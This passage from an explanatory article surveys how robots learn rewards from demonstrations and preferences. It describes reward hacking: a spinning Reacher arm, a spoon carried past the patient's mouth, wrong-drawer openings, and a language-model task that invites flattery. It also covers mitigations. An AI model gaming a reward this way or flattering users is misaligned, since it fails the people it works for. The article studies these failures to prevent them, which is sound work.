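| Comparisons of segments of any length, without mistakes | Multiplying the reward by a positive number and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order and sign of the rewards for single steps |

Many of these gaps are harmless. A potential-based term, for example, never changes which policy is best, so an engineer who only wants a good policy in the same environment doesn't need to know whether the learned reward includes one. A gap matters when two rewards that fit the data equally well would lead to different behaviour.

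The last two rows show that a judge's mistakes can be useful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a judge picks the better segment 73 percent of the time, the gap in return is one point, and a higher percentage means a larger gap. If the judge never makes a mistake, the choices show only which segment is better, without showing the size of the gap.

The size of the gap in reward between outcomes matters when an action has an uncertain result. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example with a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to end in a loss of 10 points or a win. The risky action is better than the safe one if a win is worth 11 points, because it earns 0.5 on average, but worse if a win is worth 9, because it then averages −0.5. In both cases, a perfect judge of outcomes ranks winning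 first, the safe result second and losing last, so the comparisons are identical.

The ambiguity in the second row of the table can cause errors when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world. Suppose an action in the simulator leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B otherwise, and the true reward is 1 for either. A learned reward of 2 for A and 0 for B has the same average, so it fits the demonstrations equally well. If the same action always leads to B on the real robot, its learned reward drops to 0 while the true reward is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that the average learned reward for an action can take any value wherever the action's outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. This problem doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Otherwise, demonstrations from several environments could reduce the ambiguity.

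### A constant that reverses the goal

In the fourth row of that table, the reward is fully determined only because judges can compare segments of different lengths. In practice, they nearly always compare clips of equal length, so a constant added to the reward for every step cancels out.

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal, each step has a reward of −1, and the run ends at the goal or after 100 steps. Going straight to the goal has a return of −5, and wandering until time runs out has a return of −100. If a learned reward is 2 points too high at every step, these returns become 5 and 100, and the best policy is to avoid the goal. If a learned reward is too low, a walking robot could learn to fall over immediately, provided that a fall ends the run and every step has a negative reward.

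In a small experiment in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022), an agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid, and a perfect simulated judge made 40 comparisons. The reward learned with PEBBLE correctly fell with distance from the goal, but it was positive everywhere. When the researchers forced the reward to stay between −1 and 0, the agent learned the optimal policy. That constraint added one fact about the task, that wandering should never earn a positive reward.

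Knox and colleagues got very poor results in grid tasks that could end early, unless they corrected for this. Christiano and colleagues made all runs the same length, so adding a constant to the reward would change every policy's return by the same amount. But then the designer can't use rules such as ending a run when the robot falls.

### What is the judge comparing?

The Bradley-Terry formula, as these methods use it, assumes that the judge responds to the sum of the rewards within each clip. With σ(*x*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*x*)], the formula becomes

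*P*(B better than A) = σ(*R*(B) − *R*(A))

Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to *regret* instead, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available:

*P*(B better than A) = σ(regret(A) − regret(B))

The regret of a clip is the sum of *V*\*(*s*) − *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) over its steps. Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest return the agent can still expect from state *s*, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the highest it can expect after taking action *a* there. If every action in the clip is the best available, the regret is zero. When actions have predictable results, most of the terms cancel:

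regret = *V*\*(first state) − [*R*(clip) + *V*\*(last state)]

Suppose an agent is ten steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 per step. In one clip it takes two steps away from the goal, and in the other it takes two steps towards it.

| Clip | *V*\* at the start | Reward in the clip | *V*\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two steps away | −10 | −2 | −12 | 4 |
| B: two steps towards | −10 | −2 | −8 | 0 |

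Both clips have the same total reward, so the first formula gives B a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The second gives it 98 percent, which is surely closer to what people would choose. Knox and colleagues also describe a car speeding towards a wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so a judge who added up rewards would prefer the first.

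Regret also accounts for different starting states, because it compares each clip with the best result possible from where the clip began. Wirth and colleagues had suggested a similar solution in 2017.

Knox and colleagues tested which formula describes people better by teaching participants a game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The regret formula described the answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the sum, but random guessing would score 0.69, so neither formula predicted individual answers well. The regret formula led to a near-optimal policy more often when trained on small samples of these comparisons, while both formulas always did with large samples.

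Using regret requires more knowledge, however. The judge has to recognise good actions, which is harder for a beginner than recognising good results. The algorithm has to estimate *V*\* for every reward it considers. Knox and colleagues made this practical by preparing a set of policies in advance and defining the reward as a weighted sum of known features, so they again needed the hand-chosen features that deep networks had made unnecessary.

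If judges don't choose the way the formula assumes, the network learns something different. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines judges who respond to regret while the algorithm assumes they are adding up rewards. The network then learns the *optimal advantage*, *Q*\* − *V*\*, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. If learned exactly, the advantage would still favour the right actions, but it depends on how the training environment works, so it would be less reliable in a different one.

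Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and the interface. If so, the instructions they receive also affect the learned reward.

### Putting knowledge back on purpose

Some researchers deliberately add knowledge so that the judge has fewer questions to answer. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, start with a demonstration. Their method, DemPref, uses it to estimate how likely each set of reward weights *w* is:

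*P*(*w*) ∝ exp(β *w* · Φ)

Φ lists the feature totals in the demonstration, and β sets how much to trust the demonstrator. The method then selects the comparisons expected to rule out the most remaining weights. In simulation, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons gave as good an estimate as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm.

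On the arm task, three demonstrations worked less well than one, probably because they were poor and made the algorithm too confident in the wrong weights. The simulated demonstrations came from a program that knew the true reward, so the savings may be different with human demonstrators.

Fifteen people then trained a real arm to reach a goal, keep low and avoid a box. Each used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and another, DemPref, that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They preferred the robot trained with DemPref. The reward learned from demonstrations alone often put so much weight on avoiding the box that, in a new layout, the robot didn't try to reach the goal. But participants didn't find DemPref clearly easier to use, and some complained that each new question took about 45 seconds to appear. The researchers still wrote the reward's features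 by hand, such as the gripper's height above the table.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) replace those features with a neural network. A person can guide the arm through a task, push it when it goes wrong, or rank its attempts. For the first two, the algorithm generates slightly altered versions of the person's movement and trains the network to score the original higher. This assumes the person's movement is better than the altered versions, which may be false if their hand shakes.

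Hindsight PRIOR, the method in Verma and Metcalf's 2024 paper, adds a guess about which moments in a clip mattered to the judge. A second network learns to predict what happens next, and the method measures how much attention that network pays to each earlier step. It then encourages the reward model to divide a clip's predicted return in the same proportions. If the predicted return is 10 and one step gets 30 percent of the attention, the target reward for that step is 3. The full loss is

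cross-entropy loss + λ × (average squared difference from these targets)

where λ sets how much the guess counts.

On simulated arm tasks, the method reached 80 percent success with as little as half the comparisons that other methods needed. On the window-opening task, it did better with 20 percent of the answers wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. Dividing the return equally among all steps gave much less benefit, so the attention pattern helps. But the judge was a program that added up rewards without giving any moment extra weight. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the moments people care about may differ from those that help a network predict the future.

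In their earlier method, tested on the eight-by-eight grid, a person listed eight facts that such a guess could use, including whether the agent was at the top edge or in a corner. With this list, the agent needed 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed about 96. The list works much like the hand-chosen features of early methods, except that it only guides the reward model and doesn't limit what the model can learn.

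A designer can also supply a complete but rough reward. In 2025, Cao and colleagues had a network learn a correction to an engineer's formula. Unlike a list of features, the formula also specifies which quantities are good and roughly how much each one counts, so the comparisons are needed only to correct its mistakes.

### What people still supply

The table lists the main inputs each method still needs. Every method also requires someone to choose what the learned reward can observe.

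| Method | Data from people | What the designer still provides | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Demonstrations | Features | The demonstrator is worth matching |
| AMP | Recorded movements, which can come from an animal | A task reward and its weight relative to style | The recorded movements are good ones |
| T-REX | Ranked runs | Segment length, and which parts of the screen to hide | The ranking is mostly right, and progress builds up over a run |
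| D-REX | Demonstrations | Noise levels, and examples of doing nothing | More noise makes behaviour worse |
| Rank2Reward | Videos of success | The balance between progress and resemblance to the videos | Later frames are closer to the goal |
| Christiano and colleagues' method, PEBBLE | Comparisons of clips | Clip length and rules for ending a run | The judge adds up the rewards in a clip |
| Learning from regret | Comparisons of clips | Features and a set of policies | The judge recognises good decisions |
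| Singh and colleagues' method | Photographs and yes-or-no answers | A camera view that shows the result | An image is enough to recognise success |
| DemPref | A demonstration and comparisons | Features, and how far to trust the demonstrator | The person's mistakes are random |
| Mehta and Losey's method | Demonstrations, pushes and rankings | A way to alter the person's movements | The person's movement beats similar ones |
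| Hindsight PRIOR | Comparisons of clips | The weight λ | Moments that help predict the future matter to the judge |
| Cao and colleagues' method | Comparisons of clips | A rough reward | The rough reward is a useful start |

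## Why can a reward that ranks well still train bad behaviour?

Suppose a two-legged robot makes three attempts at walking, and a person ranks them by how far the robot gets. The robot also happens to lean further forward on its better attempts.

| Walk | Distance | Average forward lean | Return at 1 point per metre | Return at 1 point per 5 degrees of lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1 metre | 5 degrees | 1 | 1 |
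| Middle | 2 metres | 10 degrees | 2 | 2 |
| Best | 3 metres | 15 degrees | 3 | 3 |

A reward for distance and a reward for lean give these walks the same returns, so the two rewards have the same Bradley-Terry loss. Adding more walks wouldn't separate the rewards as long as lean and distance rise together. But an agent trained on the lean reward can fall on its face at the start and stay there. Its 90-degree lean then earns about 18 points, six times as much as the best walk.

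This mistake is called *causal confusion*. The learned reward gives points for something that accompanies good behaviour but doesn't make it good. Adding a recording of a fall would reveal the mistake. If the person ranked the fall below the worst walk, the lean reward would get that pair wrong by 17 points, for a loss of about 17, while the distance reward would have a loss of 0.31. But the robot didn't fall in any of the recordings, and a test on similar walks wouldn't include a fall either.

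### High accuracy, poor policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how well a reward can rank and still train bad behaviour, using simulated tasks with a known true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm.

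For each task, they recorded 324 runs of a good policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, much as in D-REX. They used the true reward to label the better run in each pair, which gave 52,326 error-free comparisons. A person would need about 58 hours to label that many at four seconds each. They tested the learned reward on 1,770 comparisons between new runs, then used it to train policies.

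| Task | New comparisons ranked correctly | Success, trained on the learned reward | Success, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so the reinforcement learning was not at fault. In Reacher, the bad policy's return was 45.0 and the good policy's was 3.4.

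The Reacher arm had learned to fold up and spin. In the recordings, higher joint speeds came with slightly higher true rewards, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. At ordinary speeds the bonus hardly mattered, and the model correctly ranked a run with a folded arm below a successful reach. But the arm could spin much faster than it ever had in the recordings, and at those speeds the bonus outweighed everything else.

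Joint speed has no direct effect on Reacher's true reward, which depends on distance and effort. When Tien and colleagues removed all such distracting inputs, the policy improved greatly. In the feeding task, however, the main error involved an input that does matter, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. It rewarded the robot for carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

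More data didn't reliably solve the problem. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6 to 60 percent at feeding, but only from 4 to 10 percent at Reacher. Reacher's average true return fell from −13 to −43, even though accuracy on new comparisons rose from 93.9 to 96.6 percent. The results were better for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward gave the good policy about the same score as the bad one, and with 52,326 it gave the good one a higher score.

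Giving the reward model too few inputs also caused failures. In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time when the reward model had information about the food and 4 percent when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed the information.

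The robot did not learn to scratch an itch even with more data, a larger network and no distracting inputs. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just made a correct scratching movement. Computing that input requires a designer to write most of a reward by hand.

### How training makes rare errors common

Fluri, Lang and colleagues showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a learned reward can have low error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning one that falls far short of the best policy. Luo, Xu and colleagues cite this result in *CriticHack* (2026) as a reason to examine more than a reward model's prediction error.

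The average error on a dataset gives little weight to rare situations, but training can make those situations common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound that includes both effects:

regret ≤ (β / 2) × coverage factor × error on the labelled data

The error is the variance of the difference between the learned and the true reward. The coverage factor is large if the trained policy often does things that are rare in the labelled data. β measures how hard training pushes towards high reward. The proof assumes that training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The regret also includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The proof is written for language models, where an output is a piece of text, but the same calculation works if the output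 is a whole run of a robot.

Suppose a robot walks normally in 999 runs out of 1,000 and falls in the other. The correct reward is 0 for a walk and −1 for a fall. The reward model is right about walks but gives falls a reward of 1, so its average squared error is only 0.004. But if β is 10, training multiplies the odds of a fall by about 22,000. The robot then falls in 96 percent of its runs, about 960 times as often as in the data.

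A designer can trust a reward if its errors are small in the situations the trained policy is likely to reach. A small average error on the data is enough only if the data cover those situations well. Training tends to move the policy into situations the data cover poorly, because it favours whatever scores highest, including situations that score highly by mistake.

Tien and colleagues measured this shift on a scale where 0 means that two rewards are equivalent. Compared with a smaller reward model, a larger one was closer to the true reward in the recorded states (0.21 against 0.23) but further from it in the states that the trained policies reached (0.71 against 0.60). T-REX's score of zero in Hero and its long, inconclusive games of Pong may have a similar cause.

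*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, every learning method has some possible true reward for which poor coverage turns a small error into a much larger loss.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a reward also needs to be more accurate the more strongly it is optimised. An engineer who used the faulty reward above only to pick the best of ten recorded runs would have a 1 percent chance of picking a fall.

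### Spilled nuts and the wrong drawer

Recent *robotic reward models* are reusable evaluators built on pretrained models. They judge a video of a robot against a description of its task. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three of them, ReWiND, GVL and Dopamine, with human judgments of real robots. ReWiND learned from successful demonstrations and from altered copies that stood in for failures. GVL uses a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress. Dopamine is a vision-language model trained further on progress labels.

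The three models ordered pairs of attempts as people did 72 to 77 percent of the time when a robot picked up and placed objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and was 52 to 62 percent for tool use. Guessing would give 50 percent.

The models' rewards tended to be too high. In one video, a robot told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate while the rewards from ReWiND and GVL kept rising. Tian and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of real failures in the training data, since robotics datasets usually leave them out.

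*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which the reward from a vision-language model rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

Anyone who measured success would notice that failure, but Luo and colleagues found one that is easier to miss. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17 percent of attempts. In another 14 percent, it failed but pulled the upper drawer further out. The researchers trained this policy further with different rewards, using 5,040 attempts per training run, and tested the resulting policies from 512 starting situations. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

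| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a robotic reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another robotic reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 24 percent after training with Robometer, but only to 10 percent after training with the simulator's measure. Success rose from 11 percent to 18 percent with Robometer and 20 percent with the simulator's measure.

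Neither the success rate nor the usual test of accuracy would have shown an engineer that anything was wrong with Robometer. It scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but 54 percent of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Only about one failure in six was of that kind, so the average mostly reflected the others, most of which achieved very little and were easy to recognise.

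Ranking every success above every wrong-drawer failure might not have solved the problem. Under the starting policy, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. When training pushes only gently towards reward, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were both above it, so both replaced attempts that achieved little.

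As a simplified example, suppose every attempt earns the average reward for its type, and training multiplies its probability by exp(2 × reward). Successes then rise from 17 to 30 percent of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14 to 23 percent, even though every success scores higher. With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter most. In two of the training runs, the highest-scoring attempts were wrong-drawer failures, which began to replace successes as well.

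Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict failures before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring another cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. They predicted that Robometer would encourage the mistake in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

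### What reduces the damage?

If people compare fresh runs during training, they can see the new behaviour and rank it lower. Christiano and colleagues found this necessary in Pong, but it isn't always enough. In a follow-up experiment, Tien and colleagues took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the recordings, and retrained both the reward and the policy. After 50 such rounds, the policy still did poorly, even though the reward still had very low test error.

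The value of new labels depends on which policy produced the samples being labelled. In the example of the falling robot, 500 labelled runs from the original policy would have a 61 percent chance of containing no falls. If the engineer first trained a trial policy on the faulty reward, nearly every run would contain a fall and the error would be obvious. Dandapanthula and colleagues take their samples from a model optimised on the current reward, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. They tested this on writing clinical notes and on a task that can lead a language model to flatter the user. Correcting the reward with labels on these samples reduced reward hacking, but using labels on the original model's samples did not.

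A cheaper option is to reuse old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to old examples that resemble what the current policy does. This made language models better at summarising and chat, but reweighting can't help if the old data contain nothing like the policy's new behaviour.

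Another approach limits how far the policy may move from a trusted one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the available reward is correlated with the true one on the behaviour of a base policy. They then maximise

*J*(policy) − λ√χ²

where *J* is the return under the available reward and χ² measures how much the states and actions differ from those of the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the larger λ has to be. Language-model training usually penalises only differences in the choice of action. For a walking robot, that could miss a slight change in each step that ends in a fall, whereas a comparison of states would register a robot on the floor. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, and in a language-model task, the limit on states was better at preventing reward hacking.

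The limit works only if the distance is measured well. Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty at four strengths, using a network trained in advance to estimate the distance. None of the four helped, apparently because the agent could exploit that network's errors too. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so a tighter limit would only have slowed the increase.

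Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the available proxy. In five simulated environments, this gave better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. But a correlation measured on one policy's behaviour doesn't show whether the two rewards agree in states that the policy never visits.

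An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons. The designer can use the lowest of their scores as the reward, or penalise disagreement between the models. If one model has learned distance and another has learned lean, the first gives a fall 0 points and the second gives it 18, so taking the lower score removes the incentive to fall. If every model has learned lean, they all give the fall 18 points, and the lowest score still rewards falling. Luo and colleagues mention ensembles as a way to optimise more cautiously, but Tian and colleagues doubt that estimates of uncertainty can replace failure data. Training data that contains only successes can't show how often a model mistakes a failure for a success.

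Tian and colleagues added examples of failures to GVL's instructions. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. When the examples also showed what reward each moment of a failure should receive, accuracy rose by about 10 percent, even for pouring and tool use. GVL still made many mistakes, and the researchers did not test whether the gains lead to better policies.

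A person can also give a reason with each comparison. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of someone who always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one. The choices alone don't show whether size or colour matters, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" does. Their method converts the reason into a direction in the model's learned feature space, and trains the model to predict the preference mainly from differences in that direction. When conditions changed, for example when the colours were swapped, it ranked new examples up to 1.5 times as accurately as the methods they compared it with. On new tasks, the resulting policies performed up to twice as well.

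The largest measured improvement on the drawer task came from a correction aimed at one fault. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position and scored new images of the scene, so opening the wrong drawer earned little reward. With this change, training with Robometer raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had caused trouble, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and the robot never stacked the wrong cube.

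The correction requires a simulator and a list of the objects that matter, so it again depends on knowledge of the task. It also had to allow for accidental contact. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved didn't work, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

Engineers can look for this fault before training, but only if they have already thought of the type of failure. They run the starting policy 120 to 512 times, label the outcomes, and check whether wrong-object failures score higher on average than the behaviour they would replace. The check was right in all nine cases that Luo and colleagues tried, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

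### Are written rewards any safer?

Hand-written rewards fail in the same way. In the traffic simulation, for example, the agent raised the average speed by stopping its cars on the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same definition of reward hacking for hand-written and learned rewards. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a reward from any source can leave out a relevant condition or contain errors that an agent can exploit.

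A written reward is easier to inspect and repair than a learned one. If an engineer had written the lean reward as a formula, anyone could work out that a fall earns 18 points and delete the term. For the Reacher network, Tien and colleagues had to calculate how much the reward changed with each input at each moment of a run. This revealed the bonus for speed, but Reacher has only 13 inputs, each with a clear meaning. The same calculation would be harder to interpret for a reward model that works from video, because it receives thousands of pixels and no single pixel represents "the wrong drawer".

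People can read a formula and still miss its faults, as the crash penalties for self-driving cars showed. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use comparisons to find and correct such faults. They train a policy on a written reward, compare its runs with those of a reference policy and, like Cao and colleagues, fit a correction and add it to the formula.

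Hand-written rewards usually fail by giving too much reward for something bad, and the loss used to fit the correction reflects this. Where the formula already ranks two runs the same way as the judge, the loss keeps the correction close to zero. Where the rankings differ, it favours lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one. In the traffic example, the correction would mostly reduce the reward for blocking the ramp.

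On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, learning a correction to the hand-written reward took far fewer comparisons to produce good policies than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a simulated judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model. The correction is a neural network, so an engineer can read the original formula but not the correction.

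## Can pretrained models remove the work of each new task?

Each new task normally needs a new hand-written formula or new human comparisons, because a reward for one task, such as walking, can't score a robot on another, such as folding shorts. Pretrained models might change this because they already contain a lot of general knowledge. A large language model has been trained on code and descriptions of many tasks, so it could write the reward as code. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can often recognise an open drawer without extra training on drawers, so it could score the robot's behaviour from images.

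### A language model writes the code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial-and-error loop that most human designers follow:

1. A language model receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, which names the variables a reward can use. It writes several candidate rewards as code.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate and scores the policy with a *fitness function*, a measure of success that a person has supplied. Some candidates don't run at all, and others run but train poor policies.
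3. The system takes the best candidate of the round and summarises its training in text, including how each reward term changed as the policy learned.
4. The language model reads the summary and writes a new set of candidates.

After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the candidate with the highest fitness from any round. A fitness score shows that a reward failed, and the summary helps explain why. If the summary shows the term for upright posture at its maximum from the first minute while the term for speed stays at zero, the next version can change the balance between them.

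In 2023, Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. Its rewards beat the human-written ones on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent on a normalised scale. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen, after learning to turn it to given orientations. The comparison favoured Eureka in one respect, because its search picked rewards using the same measure of success that the researchers used for the comparison, while the human rewards stayed as the benchmarks' designers had left them.

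Eureka chooses the reward's terms and weights, but someone still has to write the fitness function. This is easier than writing a full reward because the function only has to measure success, not guide a policy that is still learning. If the fitness function contains a mistake, the search will favour rewards whose policies exploit it.

The language model also needs a simulator with suitable variables. According to the setup instructions for Ma and colleagues' code, users should check that ordinary reinforcement learning works in their new environment, describe the task, and prepare the environment's code before the first search. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that reward code works best in simulators or in laboratories with extra sensors. In an ordinary kitchen, for example, no variable holds the exact position of a cup.

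Finally, the search replaces an engineer's time with computing, and current systems such as *R^2E* still train dozens of policies for each task.

### Leaving the weights to a demonstration

Chen, Moorman and Gombolay argue in *ELEMENTAL* (2024) that language models are good at naming what matters in a task but poorly suited to deciding how much each thing counts, though this may not hold for current models. Their method has a vision-language model write the features and uses a demonstration to set the weights.

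The model receives the environment's code, a description of the task and a picture of the demonstration. For a walking robot, this is a single image with successive poses laid over one another. For a robot arm, where such an image would be cluttered, robotics experts pick four frames. The model then writes a Python function that calculates the features. All features start with equal weight, and a version of the maximum entropy method adjusts the weights in proportion to

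average feature totals in the demonstration − average feature totals under the current policy

Suppose the reward has two features, distance covered and time spent upright, each with a weight of 0.5. The demonstration scores 10 and 8 on them, and the policy scores 6 and 9. The differences are 4 and −1, which the method rescales to 0.8 and −0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.58 and 0.48, or 0.55 and 0.45 after they are scaled to add up to 1. The policy then trains on the new weights, which give relatively more reward for covering distance.

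After this training, the vision-language model receives the remaining differences between the policy's totals and the demonstration's, and revises the features. The demonstration serves the same purpose as Eureka's fitness function. But the features have to be calculated for the demonstration too, so someone has to record its states as well as the video.

ELEMENTAL improved success over earlier methods by 42.3 percent on standard simulated tasks and by 41.3 percent on versions that Chen and colleagues altered. The altered tasks are the better test, because a language model's pretraining data may include the published rewards for the standard ones.

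Other methods combine reward code with judgments of behaviour. One example in the survey by Guoqiang Liang and colleagues is CoRe, which takes reward code and adds a correction learned from a vision-language model's preferences. Cao and colleagues similarly used comparisons to correct an engineer's formula.

### A model takes over the comparisons

RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, keeps the approach of Christiano and colleagues but replaces the human judge with a vision-language model. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, this model compares pairs of observations, and a separate reward model learns from these comparisons. Each observation is a single image from the robot's attempts, and the reward model trains with the Bradley-Terry loss. The person only has to describe the goal in words. Since the robot gets its reward from the smaller reward model, the vision-language model doesn't have to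 run at every step.

This saves the judge's time, but RL-VLM-F still learns a separate reward model for each task, as Wang, Niu and colleagues point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026). Single images also don't show how the robot moved. And a pretrained model may make the same mistake every time, such as taking a cloth lying beside a box for one draped over it, in which case thousands more comparisons won't correct the error.

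### Making failures out of successes

Robotic reward models go further and are meant to evaluate many tasks with a single model. Many of them output a *progress reward*, an estimate of how far the task has advanced at each moment. The order of frames in a successful video provides training labels with little labeling effort, but a robot that is still learning mostly fails, and large robot datasets contain few failures.

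In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) therefore turned successes into failures, the reverse of Hindsight Experience Replay. They used language models to write new instructions for existing videos. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot deserves partial credit if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it was to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short so that the task remains unfinished. Another model checks the results and discards doubtful ones. They then added RoboArena, a collection of real robot attempts that people had scored, for a total of 45,072 training examples.

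They trained two sizes of vision-language model to grade a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). On 2,831 attempts whose labels people had checked, the larger model was off by 0.67 of a grade on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Training without the artificial failures raised the smaller model's error from 0.85 to 1.45.

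The researchers then used the grades to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to the reward model. The table gives success in 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. That correlation doesn't rule out failures like those in Reacher and the drawer task, because the tests compared only versions of one model at different stages of its training.

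### Why Robometer compares attempts

Robometer, the model whose rewards encouraged a robot to open the wrong drawer, scores each frame of an attempt. A single grade for the whole attempt doesn't show which moment went wrong. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026, *ROBOMETER*) trained the model on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot, including simulated runs and many real failures.

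For a successful demonstration, the progress label for frame *t* out of *T* is *t*/*T*, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. Failed attempts can't be labeled this way. If a robot carries a cup for most of a video and drops it at the end, the formula would still give the last frame a 1. A person would have to decide how much progress each frame shows. A comparison is much easier, because the person only has to say that the failed attempt was worse than a successful one.

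During training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos, and learns to predict which video shows the task done better. Both videos have eight frames, so length can't serve as a clue. Some pairs contrast a good attempt with a worse one at the same task. Others show two different tasks, and the video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress label of zero throughout. The rest pair a successful video with a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards. Nobody has to label these pairs by hand.

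The model has three outputs, which it learns together:

total loss = progress loss + success loss + preference loss

The first two outputs apply to each frame, and the third to the pair of videos. All three depend on the same network, so what it learns by comparing attempts can also improve its progress scores.

The table shows what the comparisons add on 976 videos from scenes that were not in the training data. The first column measures how steadily the score rises with time in successful videos. The second measures how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

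| Training | Rises with time | Orders attempts correctly | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
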